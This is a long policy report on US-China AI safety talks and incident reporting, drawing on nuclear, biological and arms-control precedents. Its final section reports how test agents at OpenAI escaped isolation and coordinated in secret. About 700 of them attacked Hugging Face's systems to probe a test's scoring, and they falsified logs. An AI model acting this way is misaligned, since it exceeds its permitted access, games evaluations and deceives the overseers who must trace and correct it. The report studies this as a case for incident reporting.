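DeepSeek and Moonshot did not answer Reuters's questions before the session, so their reasons for declining are unknown. The location may have been a factor, since the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. But Reuters noted that the heads of Chinese AI companies have rarely spoken in public about losing control of AI, so they might have declined a televised debate in Geneva too.

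The speakers who did come made some practical requests. Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reported that Delangue, whose company OpenAI's agents had attacked that summer, wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents.

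The governments were further apart. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council to concentrate on sharing best practices, "not establishing a global regulatory scheme", as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation, which was closer to Amodei's request than anything Kratsios said. But he also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. In a public session, delegates speak partly to an audience at home, and none has to answer follow-up questions about how a test was run.

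Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin, said that dialogue on AI should be inclusive, based on consensus and intergovernmental, according to Xinhua. Edelman explains that in UN usage "intergovernmental" generally means that companies and civil society are not invited. A forum on those terms would be neutral between the United States and China, but it would exclude the people who know what happened inside the laboratories.

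The UN General Assembly also created two standing bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting of governments and others, with its first full sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It launched in New York as part of a week of meetings that *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) described as a major effort to assess AI and consider curbs on its use.

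The panel could become a source of facts that neither rival wrote, but it cannot make a company hand over records. The American vote also shows that a body with an international membership can still look partisan to one of the two governments that matter most.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Chinese officials suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. It would give developing countries more of a say and help them to use AI. It would not be neutral in any of the three senses, because it would have a Chinese location, a Chinese sponsor and probably a good deal of Chinese money. An American administration that rejects UN governance of AI is unlikely to accept governance by a body based in Shanghai. Chinese developers could still use the organisation to explain their safety practice to other countries, and some of those explanations would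 reach American readers.

### Is Singapore still neutral?

Singapore has been the favourite choice of meeting place. In 2023 Guest and colleagues recommended it, along with Switzerland, for its fairly good relations with both powers. On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced that Singapore and eight other countries had joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains.

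VOA (2026) reported that the signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. They also call for coordinated action against "non-market policies and practices", a phrase Washington commonly uses for Chinese subsidies. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative that Singapore joined at its launch in December 2025. The State Department said then that it did not mean to isolate any country. Asked about the declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines and forming closed groupings. In VOA's account, she criticised the grouping but did not single out Singapore.

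Singapore is now a party to US policy on chips and technology security, and has promised to help stop technology from leaking to US rivals. This matters little for a conference where scientists discuss how to test a model. Canada's membership of NATO did not keep Soviet scientists away from Pugwash, and Singapore has kept close ties with China for decades. It matters more if Singapore is to hold confidential accident reports or run shared computers, because Chinese participants would have to trust its government.

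Other obvious hosts have similar problems. Britain, which Hürriyet Daily News says will put AI at the centre of its 2027 G20 presidency, also signed the declaration, as did Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Switzerland did not, but it adopted EU sanctions on Russia in 2022, and Moscow has since refused to treat it as neutral. Each rival decides for itself whether a host is neutral, whatever the host declares.

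A neutral host also cannot make officials talk once they have arrived. At a security conference in Singapore in June 2023, China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, who was under American sanctions, shook hands with the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, at dinner but refused to hold a meeting with him. The best sign of Singapore's standing after the declaration will be whether Chinese state-backed institutes keep sending people there.

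### Advice for people who organise talks

The IAPS study uses past dialogues and the literature on unofficial diplomacy to advise on meetings of mostly technical experts from the United States, China and preferably other countries, who do not represent their governments. Its summary lists the choice of location under logistics, next to translation. Far more of the advice is about the participants and what they can safely say.

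- Find funders whom neither side sees as partisan.
- Invite people who want to improve safety and will keep to the rules, and include third countries so that the meeting looks less like a contest between two.
- Keep confidential who said what. If attendance itself is risky, publish only some of the names.
- Treat the meeting as a joint inquiry into technical questions, and split into working groups when the whole room is stuck.
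- Make clear how little influence each participant has, so that trust survives when someone's employer acts against the views that person expressed.
- Ban the sharing of technical details that would help to build stronger models, and steer away from military uses.
- Publish a summary if the participants agree, because it tells each country that experts in the other are worried too.

Some of these recommendations conflict. Keeping the guest list secret makes it easier for people to attend, but Guest and colleagues accept that it may make the meeting less credible. Bringing back the same people each time strengthens their relationships but limits how widely contacts spread. Choosing constructive participants means that the engineers and officials who most distrust the other side are the least likely to be invited, even though theirs are the minds that would need to change.

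The study also warns that meetings can do harm. Participants may go home more excited about powerful AI than frightened of it. Colleagues may accuse them of helping an adversary, and officials may resent what looks like private foreign policy. When a safety-minded engineer loses influence this way, it sets back the cause the meeting was meant to serve.

Guest and Williams worry that discussions could leak knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or information about how capable a country's systems already are. A participant may reveal those capabilities deliberately, to build trust, or accidentally, while describing where a company is investing. Guest and Williams therefore recommend subjects such as lessons from carrying out risk assessments, the use of outside testers, and methods for noticing when a system behaves abnormally. They are warier of discussing techniques that train a model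 on human feedback, since these also make the model more useful to whoever owns it.

It is less clear whether revealing capabilities makes a race worse. Guest and Williams compare a mathematical model in which more disclosure is dangerous with one in which it is dangerous only when a small lead makes a developer much more likely to win the race. They conclude that national security is a stronger reason for discretion than the fear of speeding up the race.

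### What the place can explain

Geneva hosted a productive experts' conference in 1958 and a fruitless one a few months later. It also hosted a commission that settled disputes in the 1970s but stalled in the 1980s, and the disappointing AI talks of 2024. The city therefore can't explain why the results differed. Whether the parties had agreed on a narrow question beforehand explains more, as does whether they sent people who understood the subject and could reach someone with authority.

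Even when talks on neutral ground succeed, the location may have helped less than it seems. Governments usually look for a third country when they already want to talk, and wanting to talk would have helped them anywhere. In the AI case, the most substantial official promise, of a dialogue and an incident channel, came out of a summit in Washington. According to VOA, people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the incident channel was still not working in November 2026, and that contact on such matters still depended largely on senior officials reaching one another directly.

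The choice of venue matters more for people without diplomatic status. A minister can visit the rival's capital with little personal risk, but a DeepSeek engineer or a junior American researcher cannot count on that. Xiao Qian's argument for meeting in third countries is strong for such people, and the Chinese companies' absence from New York is at least consistent with it. But meeting in Singapore does not protect participants from an inquiry at home. Only their own governments and employers can do that, by saying in advance what they may discuss and promising not to punish them for it.

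The known cases are few and mostly famous. Many unofficial meetings left no public record, and some may have failed because a participant could not get a visa. Neutral ground probably lets more researchers attend, at low cost, but does little for officials who already have permission to meet. An organiser who has to choose should put a written agenda and permission to speak frankly ahead of a neutral venue, even if that means meeting in Beijing or Washington.

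## Do rivals report their own accidents and arms?

Rivals who agree to meet still have to decide how much to admit. Governments and companies have faced this choice for decades in nuclear power and arms control, where treaties and industry bodies call for reports on their own accidents, laboratories and weapons. Some have reported promptly and accurately, while others have lied for more than a decade. The differences between these cases suggest what an AI reporting system would need.

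### Chernobyl and the duty to give notice

Early on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. On the morning of 28 April, a worker with contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish plant about 1,100 kilometres away. The Swedes first suspected their own reactors. After other Scandinavian stations measured similar fallout, the Swedes used the winds and the mix of radioactive elements to trace it to a reactor in the Soviet Union. Soviet agencies told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. That evening, nearly three days after the explosion, the state news agency TASS published a few sentences about the accident.

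Soviet officials were much more candid that summer. In August a delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov described the accident at length to foreign experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body in Vienna. The delegation put most of the blame on the plant's operators. The agency's safety advisers accepted this at first, but in 1992 they gave more weight to the reactor's design. Its control rods could briefly raise the power when operators inserted them to shut the reactor down, and Soviet engineers had observed this effect at a plant in Lithuania in 1983. Foreigners could estimate the size of the release from the fallout, but they depended on the Soviet delegation to explain the cause.

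Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a treaty that obliges them to warn one another. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) leaves much to the discretion of the government that has had the accident.

| | What the convention requires | What it leaves to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | notice of an accident that has released radioactive material, or probably will, and may send it across a border | whether the release could matter for safety in another country, since the text sets no level of radiation |
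| Timing | notice "forthwith" to the IAEA and the countries at risk | no deadline in hours |
| Contents | time, place, facility, known or assumed cause, amount and type of release, weather, measurements, protective steps and expected spread | only what it knows at the time, and it may ask for confidentiality |
| Follow-up | regular updates, and prompt answers to affected countries | answers only as far as "reasonably practicable" |
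| Other accidents | nothing | it may give notice if it wishes |
| Disputes | talks, then arbitration or the International Court of Justice | it may opt out of both procedures when it joins |

Each party must also name a contact point available at all hours. The convention took effect in October 1986, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations. It does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily. It provides for no inspectors or penalties, so the main risk for a government that does not report an accident is that its neighbours will detect it with their own instruments.

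Governments do not always admit to releases that those instruments detect. In early October 2017, stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope that forms in reactors, but no government reported an accident. A large group of scientists led by Olivier Masson concluded in 2019 that it probably came from Mayak, a Russian complex that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied it. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were too small to harm anyone, so even if the material came from Mayak, Russia could argue that the release fell below the convention's threshold.

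The governments that agreed in September 2026 to warn each other of "AI-related incidents" will face the same difficulty. Leaving the reporting threshold undefined makes an agreement easier to sign, but it also gives governments an excuse to stay silent.

### A common scale and a confidential archive

In 1990 the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly Western countries, introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) so that governments could tell the public quickly how serious an event was. Level 0 means no safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Raters consider the harm to people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed. An event can get a rating even if no radioactive material escaped, so governments can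 use the scale to report near misses.

The country where an event happens normally rates it. After an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011, Japanese regulators first rated the accident 4. Within days, the head of France's nuclear regulator said publicly that it was closer to 6. Japan raised its rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the top level, on 12 April. The scale gave foreign experts a simple way to dispute the first rating. But it is crude at the top, since Chernobyl is also rated 7 and released several times as much radioactive material as Fukushima.

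INES is meant for the public, but the same two agencies also run a confidential archive for specialists, now called the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. It began among Western countries around 1980, and the IAEA opened it to all its members in 1983. National coordinators, usually at the regulator, send in reports that describe an event, its causes and its lessons. Regulators and plant operators in the participating countries can read the reports, but the public sees only occasional summaries.

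An accident in the United States showed why such an archive was needed. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time. The reactor manufacturer's engineers saw the danger, but no clear warning reached other plants with similar reactors. Eighteen months later the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and about half the reactor core melted.

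An archive helps only if people act on it. In *Regulatory Challenges in Using Nuclear Operating Experience* (2006), the Nuclear Energy Agency observed that almost all the significant events recently discussed at international meetings had happened before in some form. Honest reporting had not stopped failures from recurring, even in an industry with strict regulators and fairly similar reactors.

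### Operators who inspect one another

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. After Chernobyl, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow in May 1989 and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to do the same worldwide. Every company running a commercial nuclear plant has joined. The founders divided the work between regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, with a small coordinating office in London, so neither bloc controlled the association.

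Its main tool is the peer review, a confidential inspection of one plant by people who run others. A team that usually includes foreigners spends two or three weeks at the plant. The reviewers watch the control room and maintenance work, interview staff and compare what they see with standards that all members have accepted. They tell the plant's managers where the plant falls short, and reviewers return later to check progress. Neither the public nor foreign governments receive the report.

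Managers can speak more openly to such a team because it can't fine them and won't publish what they say. The visitors also know the work well enough to notice wrong answers. An AI company could more easily mislead a diplomat who asks about its tests than an engineer who spends two weeks watching people run them.

Secrecy makes a bad plant easier to ignore, however, so the system also needs pressure from other members. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains how American companies applied this pressure. They believed that another serious accident at any plant could end public support for all of them. INPO therefore graded the plants and let company heads see how their rivals compared. The companies' jointly owned insurer also took the grades into account.

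Rees's best-known case is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised it for years without much result. In March 1987 the government's regulator used its legal powers to shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure helped to remove them, but only after the regulator had acted.

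WANO had less power to pressure its members because they operated under many governments and had no common insurer or regulator. By its own figures, the rate of unplanned automatic shutdowns fell by more than half in the 1990s. WANO may have contributed, but operators were also replacing old equipment and facing stricter regulators then. Outsiders can't compare plants before and after a review because the reviews are secret. In 2003 WANO's own chairman, Hajimu Maeda, warned members about complacency and a declining willingness to learn from one another.

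Two Japanese power companies hid safety problems for years, even though they belonged to WANO and could have reported them through confidential channels. In 2002 Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years. A contractor's former employee had exposed the falsification by writing to the government. In 2007 Hokuriku Electric admitted that control rods had slipped out of position at its Shika plant in 1999 and started an uncontrolled nuclear reaction. TEPCO then disclosed a similar event at Fukushima Daiichi in 1978. If TEPCO had reported it at the time, Shika's operators might have known to guard against it.

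The 2011 disaster exposed a different weakness in WANO's reviews, which then looked mostly at how staff ran a plant and much less at whether its design could survive a flood. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers had calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike the plant, which could withstand less than half that height. The company ordered further study and gave the figure to its regulator only four days before the disaster. After the accident, WANO's members agreed to more frequent reviews that would also cover design and emergency preparation. TEPCO's reporting had not improved much, either. The company took two months to acknowledge that the reactor cores had melted, and in 2016 an inquiry for TEPCO found that its president had told staff to avoid the word "meltdown".

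### Yearly returns on biology

Governments have been less honest about weapons, partly because instruments detect some secrets more easily than others. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, accidentally released anthrax spores and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Unlike the fallout from Chernobyl, the spores set off no alarms abroad, and the government kept to that story for 13 years.

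The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, banned the weapons the laboratory was working on, but it has no verification system. In 1986 its members agreed instead to send each other yearly reports. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), governments are asked to list their high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, relevant laws and vaccine factories. In 1991 the members added a form on past weapons programmes and a cover sheet on which a government can declare that it has nothing to report.

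Participation was low for decades, and no more than half the members sent a return in any year before 2021. It has since improved.

| Year | Returns |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 106 |
| 2024 | 113, the highest so far |
| 2025, up to 12 September | 108 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a bulletin by an independent observer of the talks. The 2025 count comes from the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The convention had 189 members by then, so about 57 percent had reported with more than three months of the year left.

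Training seems to have helped. Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit, told delegates in August 2025 that his staff had run 55 training events since 2022. The number of members that had never sent a return fell from 62 in 2020 to 35, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). But officials in some governments had no legal authority to demand the information from other ministries, which training could not fix.

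Participation is a poor guide to the quality of the returns. For *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, most of whom worked with national delegations. Many worried that information was missing or false, sometimes deliberately. Several thought governments choose to leave out anything incriminating or not already available elsewhere. Honest mistakes are also common, because countries disagree about what counts as biological defence. No official body checks the returns or asks governments to explain discrepancies, so readers often can't tell whether an error is deliberate.

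The forms are also out of date. The members last made major changes in 1991, when large state laboratories did most of the work that worried them. As Shearer and colleagues' interviewees pointed out, many companies and universities can now do dangerous research in ordinary laboratories that the forms don't cover. Each return covers the previous calendar year and is due on 15 April, so a government can wait 15 months to declare an outbreak that began in January. Disease researchers usually read about such an outbreak online long before then.

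At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit polled about 60 of the officials who deal with the convention in their own countries. Only 7 percent regularly looked at other countries' returns, and 29 percent never did. The public can't check most of the 2025 returns, because governments restricted 65 percent of them to other members. Shearer and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which governments see little value in the returns, so they put little effort into them, which makes the returns even less valuable.

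The returns can be useful to the country that files them even if no other country reads them. Several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that compiling a return showed them which laboratories and rules their own country had. Compiling an AI incident report might have a similar effect in Washington or Beijing.

Rivals can also disagree about what the reporting form should cover. Russia has proposed that governments declare military biological work they carry out abroad. One of the experts thought this information would be useful in principle, but could not take the proposal seriously because they feared Russia wanted the information for disinformation. Russia was still pushing for the change in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By then, delegates had provisionally agreed on about 90 percent of a report on strengthening the convention,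 but they still disagreed about verification and other subjects. They had one more session, in December 2026, to finish the report.

### The Soviet weapons programme

The Soviet Union sent returns from the first round in 1987, while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. The arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg told Congress that the programme had 40 to 50 research and production sites (*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, U.S. House of Representatives, 2014). They belonged to three ministries and to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. By 1987 Biopreparat could have made 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week if ordered to, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

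The outside world learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in October 1989 and told British intelligence about it. The American and British governments then confronted Soviet leaders in private, and foreign experts visited some of the sites in early 1991, but their hosts still denied it. In April 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme. CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, calls this the only time a superpower has admitted to totally violating an arms control treaty made since the Second World War.

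Russia also reported the old programme on the form for past activities, which the members had created only the year before. The form gave Russia's new government a place to confess, but the defectors and the collapse of the Soviet Union had made the government willing to use it. The confession was incomplete. According to a study from the National Defense University in Washington, even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about the most important decisions, so their accounts leave gaps. In a book reviewed in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas write that outsiders still do not know what has happened at three military laboratories since 1992.

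Admitting the violation also brought Russia little goodwill. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that in September 1992 a US official dismissed the idea of a reciprocal gesture, on the grounds that America had kept the convention and Moscow had broken it for 20 years. The three governments did agree to visit one another's civilian sites, but the visits ended within a few years in a dispute over visits to military sites.

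Honest returns can also fail if the reader has already decided not to believe them. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, but its intelligence agencies later fed Moscow false hints that work continued. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think this may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. After interviewing former officials, Leitenberg concluded that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to break the convention. Even so, an American return that truthfully declared no weapons programme would have looked much like a false one to a suspicious Soviet reader.

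### Arms sales and nuclear tests

Governments report less to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, but readers have a better chance of checking what they report. The General Assembly created the Register in December 1991, after Iraq had bought a huge arsenal and invaded Kuwait. Each year, governments report how many weapons they exported and imported in seven categories, such as tanks, combat aircraft and warships. The buyer and the seller should both report the same sale, so readers can compare the two entries. The entries often differ, sometimes only because the two governments count a delivery at different times, but readers can at least ask about the difference.

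Participation peaked at about 125 countries in the early 2000s, then fell sharply. In recent years, usually only 40 to 70 have reported. Most large exporters kept reporting for much of this time, so the Register covered more of the trade than those figures suggest. But governments don't have to report weapons they make for themselves, so the Register reveals little about the arms of countries that build most of their own, such as the United States and China.

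China stopped reporting for about a decade from the late 1990s because the United States had listed its arms sales to Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China. The American figures were accurate, but China objected to including Taiwan in a register of sales between states. Something similar could happen to an AI ledger, for example if one government named the other's military as the likely source of an incident.

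The body that watches for nuclear tests avoids most of these problems because it collects its own measurements. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it. Its preparatory organisation in Vienna has still built most of a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Four kinds of station record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

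The stations send their data to Vienna, where analysts pick out events that might be explosions. Member governments receive both the raw data and the analysis, and decide for themselves what happened. When North Korea announced its first nuclear test in October 2006, other governments could check the claim against this data. More than 20 stations recorded the explosion, although its force was less than a kiloton and the network was far from complete. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected a trace of radioactive gas consistent with the test.

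The network still depends on the countries that host its stations. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian military test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five nuclear specialists. Several Russian radiation stations stopped sending data in the days after, and a Russian deputy foreign minister said that sharing the data was voluntary. Stations elsewhere had already recorded the blast, and every member could see that the Russian data had stopped. A government that doesn't send its annual report on biology attracts much less notice, because dozens fail to send one every year.

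### Which of these conditions AI has

AI only partly meets the condition of outside detection. Large training runs are hard to hide. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear-related equipment under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He thinks this makes training the largest models about as suitable for international oversight as nuclear energy, though he accepts that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the comparison.

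But a sensor that can detect a large training run would not detect an accident. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the incident resembles Chernobyl, because the victim has its own evidence. Hugging Face could publish its account of the July 2026 attack regardless of what OpenAI said. If a model deceives its testers inside a laboratory, the incident is closer to Sverdlovsk, because the developer may hold all the evidence. Outsiders would then depend on someone like Pasechnik or the contractor's former employee who exposed TEPCO, and such people usually come forward years late.

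AI developers have less reason than nuclear operators to care about one another's mistakes. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany permanently closed eight of its 17 reactors, although none of them had failed. Most American utilities in the 1980s also had regional monopolies, so a company could help a badly run plant without losing customers to it. AI companies often sell to the same customers. An accident at one could lead to stricter rules for all of them, but it could also send its users to a competitor. The incentive is even weaker between countries, because a Chinese developer might gain from an American scandal. Only an accident bad enough to turn the public against AI in general would give developers a similar common interest to that of nuclear operators.

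Confidentiality is easier to arrange, but the nuclear and biological records show that the value of confidential reports depends heavily on who reads them. Biological returns mostly go to officials who rarely open them, whereas WANO's reviews go to managers who run the same kind of plant and may have to fix the same fault. The best readers of an AI accident report would be engineers at other developers. If an American report went to China, those readers would be the engineers whom American agencies accuse of copying American models. If the two governments kept such reports to themselves, they would lose the readers most likely to notice a false explanation or learn from a true one.

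A narrow format is the condition that AI reporting could most easily meet. States report one number under INES and a few counts to the Register, and outsiders have challenged or compared these figures. Biological returns must describe whole research programmes, which makes them harder to compile and check. An AI report could begin with a few facts that the other side can test, such as when the incident began, which outside systems the model reached and when the developer stopped it. The developer and the victim could each file a report, as buyers and sellers do with the Register. This would work only for incidents that spread beyond a laboratory. A narrow form would make reports of failures inside a laboratory easier to compare, but a developer could still say that it had nothing to declare.

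## What AI developers report now, and how a shared record could work

A government can't warn its rival about an accident it hasn't heard of. Whether an AI company reports a failure today depends on where it operates, what the failure damaged and whether anyone outside the company noticed. A shared record between the United States and China would have to start from the current mix of press-based databases, state and national laws, and voluntary disclosures.

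### Records built from the news

The AI Incident Database, run by an American non-profit, has been open to the public since 2020. Its editors take press reports and public submissions, group reports of the same event under one number, and note who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. They include near misses as well as harm. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56 percent more than the year before. Growing press interest in AI may explain part of the rise.

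The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has run a similar monitor since 2023. It uses software to pick out AI incidents from news articles around the world, so it covers more events but with less human checking. In February 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting format with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, for details such as the severity of the harm and the kind of system involved. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh suggest using this format and the AI Incident Database as templates for notices between the U.S. and Chinese governments. China does not belong to the OECD and might prefer a form it had helped draft.

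Both databases depend on someone telling a journalist. They probably contain most incidents with an angry victim and very few that happened entirely inside a laboratory. State control of the Chinese press is likely to reduce the number of Chinese entries further.

### What the law makes developers report

Four sets of rules matter most for the largest developers. The European deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice. The EU's AI Act itself only requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

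| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | injury or death from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | state Office of Emergency Services | an anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
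| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | much the same events | 72 hours | a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | a yearly report by that office |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | the EU's AI Office | usually nothing |
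| China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, since November 2025 | network incidents above a set size, whether or not AI caused them | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | provincial cyberspace office, or the sector's regulator and the police for critical infrastructure | usually nothing |

The Chinese deadlines are by far the shortest, but the rules concern damage to networks. They would require a report of a leak of more than a million people's personal data, but not of a model that deceived its testers without causing damage. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require reports of illegal content, which is a separate problem from loss of control.

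California's SB 53 requires developers to report deception by a model only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Developers don't have to report deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it. The state also exempts the reports from its public records law, so outsiders can't learn from the state which companies have filed one.

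No US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, as Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Two bills that address this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and does not require them to notify a regulator. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for companies to report breaches and attacks to the government, but it has no regulatory powers of its own.

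Beijing has more authority over its companies. But according to Lee and Hedlin, many of the people who understand the models best work outside the government, at research institutes that can't demand to see a company's internal records.

Chinese officials seem to be taking accidents more seriously. Karson and Koh note that the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In September 2026 the government published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it also released in English, clearly for foreign readers. *AI race*, an opinion column in Mint, describes the framework as warning of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI that might escape human control.

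### How many developers publish their tests

Outsiders can use a developer's safety test results to see how it looks for problems, and its accident reports to see which ones it missed. Concordia AI found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results in the past year.

There is no American figure on quite the same basis. The closest is in the July 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The index found that three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had reported substantive tests for abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons. The other two American-owned companies, Meta and xAI, had not, and neither had the two Chinese ones, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

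The figures "three of five" and "five of ten" measure different things, so they do not show that the countries are about level. Concordia counted any safety result, including tests of whether a chatbot refuses offensive requests, whereas the Institute asked for tests of the most dangerous abilities. The Institute's figure is also older. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model. The American share should therefore have risen, although the law largely lets developers choose the tests.

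Chinese practice is changing too. Z.ai and Concordia are developing a framework that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer could release a green model in full, would stage or restrict the release of a yellow one, and would hold back a red one until reviewers had examined it. Lee and Hedlin see the framework as a possible template for other Chinese companies.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

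The best-documented AI incident so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which began while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | the agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish theirs |

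The victim went public four days before OpenAI identified itself as the source of the attack. OpenAI had the agents, the test environment and the records, but still needed a week after the attack ended to do this. The agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report recounted by VOA, and this may be one reason for the delay. A developer that relies on a misbehaving system's logs may learn of an attack later than outsiders do.

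The outside investigators found out much more about how the attack worked. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR judged that the attack was aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked, and less at stealing the answers.

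A foreign government would want that last finding more than any other, because it suggests that no person ordered the attack. Hugging Face could hardly have established this alone, because it could see what the intruders did on its systems but not what the agents had told each other beforehand. METR almost certainly needed OpenAI's cooperation to learn what they had said. The finding became public 44 days after the attack ended. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing would have had to decide how to respond long before it could read METR's explanation.

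Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team turned to an open Chinese model for its defence only after the safeguards of closed American models had blocked its requests (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). A ledger that recorded only the attacker's actions would have left out this problem for defenders. American developers could address it by giving verified defenders a way past the safeguards in an emergency.

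SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so only the clause on deception could apply. The agents falsified logs during a test, and the clause exempts tests designed to provoke deception. That exemption probably doesn't cover this test, which OpenAI designed to measure hacking. But OpenAI could still argue that the episode did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. If lawyers can dispute whether the most famous AI accident of the year met the threshold, many lesser cases will be unclear too.

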